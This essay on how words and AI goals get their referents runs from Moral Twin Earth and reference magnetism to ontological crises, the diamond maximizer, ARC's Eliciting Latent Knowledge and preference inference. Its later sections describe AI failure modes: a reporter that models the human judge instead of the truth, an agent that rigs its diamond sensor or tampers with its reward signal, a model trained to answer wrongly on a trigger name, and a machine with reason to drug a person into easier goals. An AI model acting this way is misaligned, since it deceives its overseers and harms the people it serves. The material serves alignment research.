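Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons presented the puzzle in 1992 as an objection to naturalists who treat 'right' like 'water'. According to these naturalists, 'right' refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it, whether or not anyone can say what that property is. Suppose that on Earth this property is a consequentialist one, roughly that of having the best results. Horgan and Timmons then imagine Moral Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours except that its people feel guilt a little more readily and sympathy a little less. Because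 of this, a different property regulates their use of 'right', one concerning duties that people must respect whatever the results. Otherwise their word works like ours. They are generally inclined to do what they call 'right', and they give it great weight when deciding how to act.

If someone on Earth says 'it is right to kill one innocent person to save many' and someone on Moral Twin Earth says 'it is not right', the causal theory implies that both could be speaking truly about different properties. Yet they seem to disagree. *moral twin earth* (2011) contrasts this with Putnam's example of a planet whose lakes contain a different liquid. If we say 'water is H2O' and the people there say 'water is not H2O', nobody thinks we disagree, because we are plainly talking about different substances. So 'right' doesn't seem to get its reference the way 'water' does.

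Horgan and Timmons conjecture that the same problem will arise for any naturalist account of how moral words get their referents. Whatever facts are supposed to fix reference, one can describe another planet where those facts differ but the word guides action in the same way. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, they later extended the objection to moral functionalism, which Frank Jackson has defended. On Jackson's version, moral words refer to the properties that fit a community's moral opinions once they have matured, which is close to global descriptivism for ethics. Communities whose opinions mature differently will then refer to different things with their moral words.

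Not everyone shares the intuition. Janice Dowell has argued that our impressions of what people mean in a language we don't speak are poor evidence for a theory of meaning. Others point out that two people can conflict over what to do without contradicting each other, as when two villages want the same river. This may describe some of what happens between the planets, but each side would also offer the other reasons and expect them to bear on a question both were asking. Still, the impression of a shared question is much stronger for a neighbour than for an imaginary species, so it is probably a mistake to rest a whole theory of reference on the more exotic cases.

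### One referent for both words

Mark van Roojen proposed in 2006 that naturalists could answer the objection with Lewis's idea, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson worked out a detailed version in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016). Mokriski (2020), in *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth*, counts several such proposals. These proposals all start from the fact that the usual naturalist theories of reference assign different referents to the two communities' moral words.

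Williams illustrates the strategy in *Normative Reference Magnets* with two communities. The citizens of Utilitas blame people for choosing an option that produces less pleasure than another they could have chosen. The citizens of Kantopia blame people for acts they could not will as a general law, which is roughly what Kant's categorical imperative forbids. Suppose the Kantopians are right about morality. Interpreting 'permissible' in Utilitas as 'produces the most pleasure' would make more of what people say there true. But if conforming to the categorical imperative is a far more natural property, the loss in eligibility outweighs the gain in fit. Both communities then use 'permissible' to refer to the same property, and the people of Utilitas are often mistaken about it.

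To solve this puzzle, reference magnetism needs more than the claim that words tend to refer to natural properties. It also needs the metaphysical assumption that one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, including the ones that other communities favour. And naturalness must count heavily in fixing reference. If it only breaks ties, it doesn't help with Utilitas, where people's opinions clearly favour pleasure and there is no tie. Schwarz would concede at most a tie-breaking role to naturalness, so someone who agrees with him can't use it to solve this puzzle.

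### How far moral properties are from physics

On Lewis's measure, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in the vocabulary of physics. No moral property seems likely to be very natural by that standard. A definition of pleasure in terms of quarks would be enormous, if one existed at all, and a definition of what a person could will as a general law would have to cover minds, intentions and societies.

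Another property may also have a shorter definition than the intended one. Suppose the right act depends on several things, such as people's pleasure, promises, fairness and a ban on killing, and on how to weigh them. Producing the most pleasure leaves out most of these, so it probably has a shorter definition. If naturalness counted as heavily as the magnetist needs, 'right' could refer to producing the most pleasure even in a community that cared about all the others. We could shorten the definition again by dropping the comparison with other options, so that an act is right if it produces any pleasure. Only the community's opinions count against these interpretations, and the magnetist has already assumed that naturalness can outweigh a lot of opinion.

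Someone who accepts the first of these results might conclude that we have a reason to believe simple moral theories even when they conflict with our judgements about cases. Weatherson's view of 'knows' has the same structure. But it would be surprising if a fact about how words refer could show that keeping a burdensome promise is wrong.

Dunaway and McPherson therefore stop measuring a property's naturalness by the length of its definition. As Williams describes their view, the basic properties of any serious science are perfectly natural, and moral theory is a serious science. On this view, permissibility is as natural as charge, however long its definition in terms of charge would be. They follow Schaffer, who takes the same approach to biology, though morality is a bolder example.

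Non-naturalists in ethics, who think moral properties are something over and above the ones scientists study, have a more direct route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they may hold that goodness or permissibility is itself perfectly natural, in which case the word for it has a one-word definition in the base language. But Horgan and Timmons directed their puzzle at naturalists, who can't solve it this way.

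Van Roojen's version makes naturalness relative to a discipline. The most natural properties for physics may not be the most natural for biology, and a word's most eligible referents depend on which discipline its users are engaged in. Laura and François Schroeter object that saying someone is engaged in ethics and not in biology already says something about what they are thinking about, which is what a theory of reference is supposed to explain.

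### A community of egoists

If many sciences supply perfectly natural properties, there may be too many magnets. The Schroeters observed that the proposal doesn't help if following convention, satisfying preferences, promoting human flourishing and obeying the categorical imperative are all equally basic. Dunaway and McPherson could answer that only some of these appear in a serious science. Williams thinks a single example is enough to defeat them.

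He imagines a community that uses a word the way we use 'wrong' but believes that the right act for each person is the one that best serves their own interests. Suppose also that maximising self-interest is a basic property in economics, psychology or some other part of the theory of what people have reason to do, and so is as natural as permissibility. Interpreting the egoists as talking about self-interest is then no less eligible and makes more of what they say true, so it is the correct interpretation on Dunaway and McPherson's theory. The egoists would be right that selfishness is permissible in their sense, and we would have no disagreement with them, so the original puzzle returns.

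Williams regards this as a structural defect. For any maximally eligible property of actions other than the moral one, we can describe a community that mistakes it for the moral property, and the theory then implies that the community's mistaken judgments are true. His other examples of such properties include being imprudent and having certain chemical causes.

The objection works less well against a non-naturalist who adds a single moral property, permissibility, to the vocabulary of physics. Self-interest has a very long definition in that vocabulary, so the egoists' word may still refer to permissibility. But this non-naturalist has to explain why we should add permissibility and not well-being, since well-being is hardly easier to define in terms of quarks.

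### What blame is for

Williams's own explanation uses his general view that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most reasonable. The explanation depends on how a moral concept works in a person's thinking. He assumes that the concept of wrongness works mainly through its link to blame. If someone judges that an act was wrong and that there was no excuse, they blame whoever did it, and if they judge that it was not wrong, this prevents them from blaming the person.

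Suppose Sally has a concept W that is linked to blame in this way. She judges that Harry's cheating in his exams was W and blames him for it, but she judges that his tactical voting was not W and so doesn't blame him for that. Williams asks which interpretation of W would make these responses reasonable, still assuming that Kant was right about morality.

- If W means 'wrong', both responses are reasonable.
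- If W means 'fails to produce the most pleasure', Sally blames Harry directly for failing to produce the most pleasure, which by assumption is not a good reason for blame. This is so even if Sally is a convinced utilitarian.
- If W means 'deceptive in pursuit of self-interest', blaming Harry for the cheating is reasonable. But judging that his vote wasn't selfish deceit shouldn't stop her from blaming him for it, because it could have been wrong in some other way.

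So W refers to wrongness. The argument doesn't require wrongness to be natural, short to define, or even open to scientific study. It also doesn't depend on Kant, since a utilitarian can make the same argument with a different property. Nor does it depend on blame. Ralph Wedgwood has suggested that the concept's main role is in deciding what to do, so that judging an act wrong leads one to prefer not doing it. A version of the argument for 'ought' could start from a role of that kind.

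Sally, a utilitarian, infers that an act is wrong from the fact that it fails to produce the most pleasure, and then blames the person who did it because it is wrong. Williams thinks that each step can be reasonable, because she arrived at utilitarianism by considering cases and arguing with people she trusts. He contrasts her with Suzy, who treats failing to produce the most pleasure as a basic ground for calling an act W, with no theory behind it, and who also blames people for acts that are W. No interpretation makes both of Suzy's habits reasonable. Williams concludes that her concept doesn't determinately refer to wrongness, and he restricts his claim about shared reference to exclude people like her. This seems right about Suzy, but a reader of the paper pointed out that intuitions about Moral Twin Earth may not be sensitive to such a fine difference in how someone's thinking is organised.

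He also considers Sarpek, a Klingon with a depraved moral code, who blames people for acts of mercy. If Sarpek's upbringing made his moral beliefs reasonable, interpreting him as thinking that mercy is wrong makes him as reasonable as possible, and his beliefs are about wrongness, as ours are. If those beliefs are unreasonable, an interpretation on which they are about something else may be just as good, and he is more like Suzy.

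Natural properties still have a place in this account. If they are better to generalise about, as green is better than grue, then words that we use in generalising will tend to refer to them. But a philosopher who has the concept of grue and refuses to generalise with it is reasonable only if the concept refers to grue, so here the same principle favours the *less* natural referent. Wrongness, failing to produce the most pleasure and failing to serve one's own interests are all good enough for generalising, so the principle can't settle which of them "wrong" refers to, and the word's link to blame has to settle it.

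The drawback is that the argument needs disputed premises about ethics, in particular that only wrongness, or something that entails it, directly justifies blame. Someone who thinks there are no facts about what justifies blame will reject all of these premises. Dunaway and McPherson also assume something about ethics, namely that it has a basic property, but they tried to explain shared reference without relying on claims about what it is reasonable to feel.

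### Other concepts we could have used

Suppose two communities each have an 'ought' that guides action in the same way, but the two words refer to different properties. Each community can do what it 'ought' to do, in its own sense, and truly say so. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks what could make one of these concepts the right one to have. A community that asks which concept it ought to use is asking with its own 'ought'. The answer may favour the concept used to ask the question, and there seems to be no neutral word for asking it.

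This is a problem for what Eklund calls ardent realism. As Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) explain it, ardent realism is the view that values can be objectively correct, so if two communities have incompatible values, at most one is right. Eklund suggests that ardent realists need what he calls referential normativity, the thesis that a word's role in practical reasoning fixes its referent. Two concepts with the same role could then never refer to different properties, so there would be no rival 'ought' to choose. Schroeter and Schroeter argue against the thesis.

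Williams's theory would explain why something close to it is true, with exceptions like Suzy. Magnetism gives the ardent realist much less, because it allows a community's 'ought' to refer to something else if the community's opinions are firm enough or its favoured property is natural enough.

Magnetism might seem to offer a different answer, that our concept is better because the property it refers to is more natural. This raises the question of why naturalness should make a concept better. Dasgupta, who invented graturalness, asks the same question about theories. His target in *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) is Lewis and Sider's claim that theories ought to use natural properties. In *Realism and the Absence of Value*, he surveys attempts to explain why natural properties deserve this preference and finds none that works. He takes this to support a view like Goodman's, on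 which the world has no categories of its own and people project theirs onto it. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, takes the challenge to be about whether facts stated in natural terms are objective, when one could state others in gerrymandered terms, and thinks a proper account of objectivity answers it.

Even if Sider is right about theories, it doesn't follow that naturalness gives us reasons to act. Charge is a perfectly natural property, but the fact that an act involves a lot of charge is no reason to do it. If someone learned that their word 'ought' referred to an unnatural property while their neighbours' word referred to a natural one, they would have learned something about language and metaphysics, but they could reasonably ask why they should behave differently.

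*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a similar point about Timothy Williamson's book. In reply to Sharon Street's example of communities with different values, Williamson says that both may express truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that one community's predicates may be more natural. The comments accept this as far as it goes, but locate the underlying problem in action, not in truth or reference. Williams's account does better here because its referents are properties that it is reasonable to respond to with blame, which gives at least the beginning of an answer to why we should care about them.

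### Values that differ slightly

The theories come apart most clearly over communities, or individual people, whose moral opinions are nearly the same.

| What fixes the referent | Opinions differ slightly | Opinions differ greatly |
|---|---|---|
| The property that regulates use | Different referents if different properties regulate the two uses | Different referents, and no real disagreement |
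| Fit weighed against naturalness | Usually the same referent, but a small difference can tip the balance | The same referent only if its naturalness outweighs the opinions of both |
| The link between judgement and blame | The same referent | The same referent, except in cases like Suzy's |

Under magnetism, the answer depends on how much more natural the shared referent is. Suppose that property P has a definition 100 bits shorter than property Q's, and that speakers judge a case correctly nine times out of ten, as in the calculation about whales and fish. Each independent judgement that fits Q and not P is then worth about 3.2 bits. A community that makes 5 such judgements and one that makes 20 both refer to P, though the second is wrong more often. A community that makes 31 still refers to P, because its judgements total about 98 bits, but one that makes 32 refers to Q, because they total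 about 101.

So two communities that disagree about a single case could be talking about different properties. One would be mistaken about all 31 of its judgements that favour Q, and the other would be correct about all 32. If Lewis is right that it is vague how to weigh naturalness against fit, then instead of a sudden change in reference there is a range of communities whose word doesn't determinately refer to either property. If P's advantage were only 2 bits, one judgement would be enough to change the referent, and magnetism would behave almost like the theories Horgan and Timmons attacked.

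On Williams's account, no number of judgements changes what a person's moral words refer to, provided that she reached them reasonably. Two people who agree about everything except whether it is wrong to break a promise in order to spare someone's feelings are talking about the same thing, and at most one of them is right. But if one of them stopped blaming people for what she called 'wrong' and only avoided their company, that would affect what her word refers to, because the argument about blame would no longer apply to it.

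Williams's result also assumes that everyone has the same reasons for blame, whatever they want. Boyd and Peter Railton think that moral reasons depend on aims that people happen to have, though those aims may be deeply rooted in human nature. If so, Williams says, his argument still works for people who share the relevant aim, however much their moral opinions differ. But it gives no guarantee for people with different aims, even if they agree about almost every case.

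## Choosing the simplest translation of an AI's goals

People can use a word for centuries without anyone working out what fixes its reference. Someone who builds an AI to pursue a goal may have to work this out in advance, because the AI may come to represent the world without the concepts its builder used to state the goal.

### An agent that changes its model of the world

Such an AI faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. He considers an agent that uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of its actions. Its goal is a utility function, which assigns each state of the model a number for how desirable it is. Suppose the model consists of moving atoms and the goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature. If the agent later adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined,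 it is no longer clear how to apply the utility function.

One could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which every model has to predict. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc objects that designers care about the world and that the signal is only a proxy for it, so the agent may do best by tampering with the signal.

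De Blanc's own method looks for a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives the probabilities that it corresponds to the various old states, so the agent can value the new state by averaging the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To choose φ, he adds a second map φ⁻¹ from the old model to the new one, which needn't be an exact inverse. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate it back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁, where T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' rules for what an action does. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates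 another, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

In de Blanc's test case, an agent models its world as a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a program ten times that started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best map sent each end to the same end, and sent the middle place to each of the two old middle places with a probability of about a half. The agent would therefore still head for the right-hand end, as one would hope. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that large models would need too much computation.

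The method uses only the structure of the two models, so it can't break a tie between maps that preserve that structure equally well. Suppose each model also contains a coin that the agent can turn over but never see, and the goal is for the coin to show heads. In the new model, the coin's sides are red and blue. One map pairs heads with red, another pairs heads with blue, and both preserve every prediction the agent could ever make about its sensors. With the wrong map, the agent would make the coin show tails.

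### An agent that is to make diamonds

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to specify an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has a crisp physical definition, so nobody has to describe human values as well. LessWrong's *ontology identification*, which like *Diamond maximizer* appeared on the website Arbital, works through an attempt to build the agent.

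In that attempt, the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They let the agent consider only simulated universes made of classical atoms, in which every carbon atom is an object of type 6. Its utility function counts the type 6 objects bonded to exactly four others of the same type. Our universe isn't made of classical atoms, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the results of quantum experiments is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe containing this computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do to ours.

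By common sense, the agent should conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along. LessWrong calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has a formula for it. The problem could come up long before an AI discovers new physics, since an agent that merely found a more efficient way to represent diamonds would also have to rebind its goal.

Even a good formula might involve a choice about values. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old goal doesn't settle whether it counts. A preference for short definitions would include it, since "six protons" is shorter than any definition that also limits the number of neutrons. Whether the designers would want that depends on what they want the diamonds for. The article compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees once we know that they have some parts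 of a human mind but not others.

The article describes the hope of finding a language of hypotheses in which the best explanation of the agent's data already has a category for diamond. Programmers who could read that language could then find the category by its description (things bonded in a certain pattern to four similar things) or by its effects (whatever causes pictures of diamonds). The agent could also ask the programmers about unclear cases, but it would have to translate "programmer" too.

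### What changes when someone has to compute the answer

Lewis's view suggests that we choose the map with the shortest definition in the new model's variables, among those that fit the agent's past predictions and the cases its designers have labelled. If no map fits perfectly, we choose the one with the lowest sum of definition length and a penalty for misfits.

Much of Lewis's reasoning carries over. For example, a scrambled map generally loses for the same reason as the swapped interpretation of 'Billy'.

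Indeterminacy in single words is also less of a worry, because an agent's behaviour depends on which states count as achieving its goal, not on what each word in the goal stands for. An agent with the goal of making 'Billy runs' true would act the same way on the swapped interpretation as on the ordinary one. The dangerous translations are more like quus, since they match the intended one in every recorded case but differ in cases nobody has checked.

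The base language is different, however. Lewis measured definitions in the vocabulary of a completed physics, where 'proton' has a fairly short definition and 'sensor' has a very long one, because a sensor is made of an enormous number of particles. An agent has only the vocabulary of its own model. Since it uses that model to predict its sensor readings, the model must have variables for them, and definitions that mention sensors are likely to be short. The invariance theorem doesn't help, because the constant it allows may be larger than these differences in length. Using physics for every goal wouldn't work either, since most of what designers care about, such as people being safe, has an enormous definition there.

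Lewis could leave the balance between naturalness and fit vague, but an agent's designers have to specify exactly how much longer a definition can be in exchange for a better fit. The agent also has to search for definitions, and it will use the shortest one it finds in the time available. If the right definition is harder to find, the agent may use a definition of the wrong thing.

Simplicity also plays a different role here than it does for Lewis. He holds that an interpretation is correct because it is the best one, but an AI's designers meant something by 'diamond', so the simplest map can be wrong. Kripke objected that simplicity can't be used to choose between hypotheses unless there is a fact for them to be right about. That objection doesn't apply here if the designers' own words have determinate referents, but simplicity is then only evidence of what they meant, and it may be bad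 evidence.

### The diamond sensor

Suppose the designers give an agent a record of 1,024 stones, each labelled 'diamond' or 'not diamond'. They took the labels from an electronic diamond sensor, which was wrong about four of the stones. The agent's new model includes protons, and 'diamond' has two candidate meanings in it, 'atoms with six protons in this lattice' and 'whatever makes the diamond sensor fire'.

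All the figures here are invented. The lattice definition takes 120 bits and the sensor definition takes 50. Each definition also needs a list of exceptions for the stones it mislabels, and picking out one stone from 1,024 takes 10 bits.

| Record | Lattice: definition + exceptions | Sensor: definition + exceptions | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 120 + 40 = 160 | 50 + 0 = 50 | Sensor |
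| With the four wrong labels corrected | 120 + 0 = 120 | 50 + 40 = 90 | Sensor |
| Corrected, with 4 staged failures added | 120 + 0 = 120 | 50 + 80 = 130 | Lattice |
| Not corrected, with 12 staged failures added | 120 + 40 = 160 | 50 + 120 = 170 | Lattice |

Given the current record, the rule picks the sensor definition by a wide margin. Changing the weight given to length would not reverse this, because the sensor definition is shorter and fits better. An agent with this map could achieve its goal by wiring the sensor to a battery.

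Correcting the four labels isn't enough for the lattice definition to win, because the other definition is 70 bits shorter, which outweighs its 40 bits of exceptions. But the result now depends on how length is weighted against misfit. The lattice definition wins if a bit of length counts for less than about 0.57 of a bit of misfit.

The other remedy is to add cases on which the two definitions disagree. The designers might put a clever fake in front of the sensor, or trigger it electrically, and label the result 'not diamond'. Each staged failure adds another 10 bits or so to the sensor definition's total. It takes four of them to reverse the result if the old labels are correct, and twelve if they aren't. A better vocabulary would help as well. If the model had a list of about a million categories that included diamond, naming it would take only 20 bits, and with corrected labels the lattice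 definition would win by 20 to 90 bits. This is the situation hoped for on LessWrong.

However, the designers can label a staged failure only if they can recognise it, which introduces 'whatever the inspectors would call a diamond' as a third candidate. Suppose that this definition takes 100 bits and that people now check every label. It has no exceptions, whatever the inspectors decide. If they never make a mistake, the lattice definition has no exceptions either, but it takes 120 bits. If they do make mistakes, it needs still more bits to cover the exceptions. Adding labels can't reverse the result, because every new label is also the inspectors' verdict.

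A full description of how people judge stones would surely be much longer than 100 bits, so one might expect this candidate to lose in practice.

### A reporter that models the judge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examine that expectation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that operates a building full of cameras and machinery to protect a diamond. One part, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with a camera, and the predicted video would look fine to a human. But the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video. The researchers therefore want to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as 'Is the diamond still on the pedestal?' from the predictor's internal state.

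They assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables that records how the probability of each one depends on others. They want the reporter to be the direct translator, which works out the value of each of the human's variables from the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether it is inside the vault. They worry that training will instead produce the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video and works out what a human who saw them would believe.

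People can label only cases in which they are sure what happened, and in those cases the two reporters give the same answers. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better, because it makes the same mistakes. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK means 'eliciting latent knowledge') describes the general worry that a search for any mapping between the two networks will find the human simulator.

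Christiano and colleagues argue that penalising complexity may not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The penalty looks promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans reason, whereas the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the size of the human simulator depends only on the human's network, while the direct translator may grow with the predictor's. They imagine a predictor that represents low-level physics and a question about how many people are in the room. As more layers separate the human's concepts from the predictor's, from rigid bodies to molecules to atoms to fields, the translation may get longer and may eventually exceed the length of a complete model of the human.

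Williams's argument about Pythagorean worlds has the same form, with lists of numbers in place of the human simulator. But the human simulator is a more worrying rival because it also gives the expected answers in new cases that people can check.

The researchers admit that the example isn't realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They are more worried that AI systems will reason in messy ways that don't correspond to human concepts at any level. But they reject a training strategy if they can describe one possible situation in which it fails, and by that standard a complexity penalty isn't enough.

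They then tried other penalties and found a counterexample to each:

- **Computation time.** The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the human simulator must reason through the human's network. But if the training questions need little reasoning, the human simulator's cost stays fixed while the direct translator's can grow.
- **Relying on late steps in the prediction.** The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last. But suppose a robber tampers with the camera and only afterwards decides whether to steal the diamond. A reporter could answer 'safe' as soon as it is settled that humans will notice nothing.
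- **Working with many predictors.** The human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. But a modified version could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other.

The researchers thought penalties on computation time were much more promising than the complexity penalty. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

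### What has followed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better proposals at the start of 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000. It had a counterexample to every main family of proposals, although some of the counterexamples needed further pessimistic assumptions.

One family of proposals used description length directly, by compressing the predictor's state so far that it no longer revealed what the video would show but could still be used to answer many questions. ARC replied that the most efficient way to compress the state may be to run the human simulator, work out which worlds a human would think possible, and encode only the differences between them that matter to the questions. This saves space by discarding whatever means nothing to humans, but it copies the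 human's errors. ARC wasn't sure that this computation was feasible, and thought that the proposal did make things harder for a bad reporter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then tried to avoid translating the predictor's variables at all. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases in which the predictor expects the diamond to stay in the vault from those in which it expects the diamond only to appear to stay there. The proposed method is to explain why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, then flag any case in which it expects to see one for a different reason. This resembles a causal theory of reference because what counts is whatever normally produces the pictures.

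According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, this work was "mostly on the back burner" by 2026, and nobody had yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC was working mainly on ways to predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights without running it on samples. It still planned to use description length, but it now wanted short descriptions of the network's structure rather than of a translation into human terms. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, back as executive director, gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

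Less pessimistic research has had some success. For instance, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt contained the name 'Bob', and could usually still recover the right answer from the models' internal activations.

### Interpreting AI systems directly

ARC wants to translate between two models of the world. Philosophers have also asked what would make it true that an AI system has a particular belief or goal.

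Lewis (1974) imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and asked how we could work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, presents this problem as a forerunner of his own programme for AI. The problem suits AI systems unusually well because the developers of a neural network have all its weights and can record its activations, while nobody has such detailed physical facts about a person.

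Chalmers argues that finding which concepts are active in a network isn't enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing 'kill humans' or 'don't kill humans'. It also matters whether the system represents something as a goal or as a fact. He therefore proposes thought logging, a running record of an AI system's relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities. For the agent meant to make diamonds, the record would have to show whether its goal is that there are diamonds or that the sensor reports them. Chalmers uses 'goal' and 'representation of the world' so broadly that even a thermostat has both, so the project doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds.

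Interpretationists would start from behaviour because, as Lederman and Mahowald define the view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also want to ground the interpretation of language models in behaviour, because they think current methods for reading a network's internal states are too fragile. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

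In ARC's example, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every case that people can check, so those answers can't show whether a reporter is describing the vault or what people will believe. To tell which it is doing, an interpreter has to test it on tampering that people know about but that it can't identify as staged, or look inside the network.

An interpreter must also decide which system has the beliefs and goals. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, Simon Goldstein describes a view he shares with Harvey Lederman, that each conversation with a language model is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, looking for one set of goals for the whole network is a mistake, and there may be a different set to translate for each conversation.

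Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's words have no literal meanings, because literal meaning requires intentions that the models can't plausibly have. The diamond problem would remain even if they were right, because an agent that acts to make a sensor fire will do so whether or not the word 'diamond' means anything when the agent produces it.

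In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) look for the source of meaning outside an AI system. They imagine a neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550, and ask what makes this number an assessment of her credit-worthiness. SmartCredit's developers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting its weights until its scores came close to those of human assessors. Cappelen and Dever adapt Kripke's causal theory to such systems because they think existing causal theories are too closely tailored to humans. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about risk because of their causal history.

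But the causal history leads back through assessors' opinions to people's credit-worthiness, so '550' might instead mean 'the score that a human assessor would have given'. This is the human simulator again, and a causal theorist needs some further reason to prefer credit-worthiness, the more distant cause. The bank can partly fix this by checking the scores against who later repaid their loans. The owner of the vault may never get such evidence, because the AI may choose a plan that leaves none.

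## Formal results on simplicity and the recovery of values

The diamond example used invented bit counts, so it shows only that a preference for short definitions could go wrong. Researchers have proved general results on this question, some about a person's values and some about the concepts in a model of the world.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

A woman who turns off her alarm and misses her morning run may want to be fit but find it hard to get up, or she may prefer to stay in bed. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from her behaviour, so that a machine can help her get it. Most assume that she chooses well apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked how much a machine could learn about a person's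 wants without assuming anything about her rationality.

They describe the person with three functions. Her policy π gives the action she takes in each state. Her reward function R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, which measures how much she wants it. Her planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her good sense and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume the machine knows π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never come up, so Kripke's problem about finite behaviour doesn't arise.

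Even so, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because there is always a planner that returns her policy π whatever reward function it receives. The machine's regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved and the one it does achieve. Whatever the machine does, its regret on some reward function it can't rule out is at least half the largest regret possible.

This isn't surprising, since the machine starts with no assumptions. The usual remedy is to prefer simple hypotheses, so Armstrong and Mindermann measured each pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity. But three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, are among the simplest.

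| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns π, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π chooses, 0 for the rest | Keep her doing what she does already |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π chooses, 0 for the rest | Get her to do something else |

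The degenerate pairs are simple because each can be produced by adding two instructions to the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair. The first runs the planner on the reward function, which gives π, and the second wraps π up as one of the degenerate pairs. In an ordinary programming language these instructions take a few lines, however complicated the person is. If they take *c* bits, each degenerate pair has a program at most *c* bits longer than the original. Someone could rig a language to give the sensible pair a two-bit code, but the argument works in any language in which the added instructions are short.

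A similar argument reverses both parts of the sensible pair (p, R). Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again, because the two changes cancel as they did when 'Billy' and 'runs' changed their referents together. The reversed pair is almost the same length as the original, so simplicity can favour what a person wants over its exact opposite by at most a few bits.

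Penalising running time as well as length doesn't help. The indifferent pair runs as fast as π itself. The greedy planner seems slower because it has to check every action, but a modified planner can recognise a policy encoded in the reward function and run it directly. Penalising only the reward function or only the planner also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because a pair could use the indifferent construction in some states and the greedy construction in the others.

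The choice of pair can affect whether a machine has a reason to manipulate people. Suppose it can drug the woman so that she single-mindedly pursues some new goal. Under one pair, she is still rational and now wants the new thing, while under another, she wants what she always wanted but the drug has disabled her planner. Both pairs correctly describe her behaviour with and without the drug. A machine that assigns even a little credence to the first pair may have a reason to drug her into wanting something that is easy to provide.

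These results concern values, not concepts, because all the pairs use the same model of the world. The machine's model includes every state and the result of each action, but the machine still can't determine which states the woman wants.

### Whether the sensible split is longer

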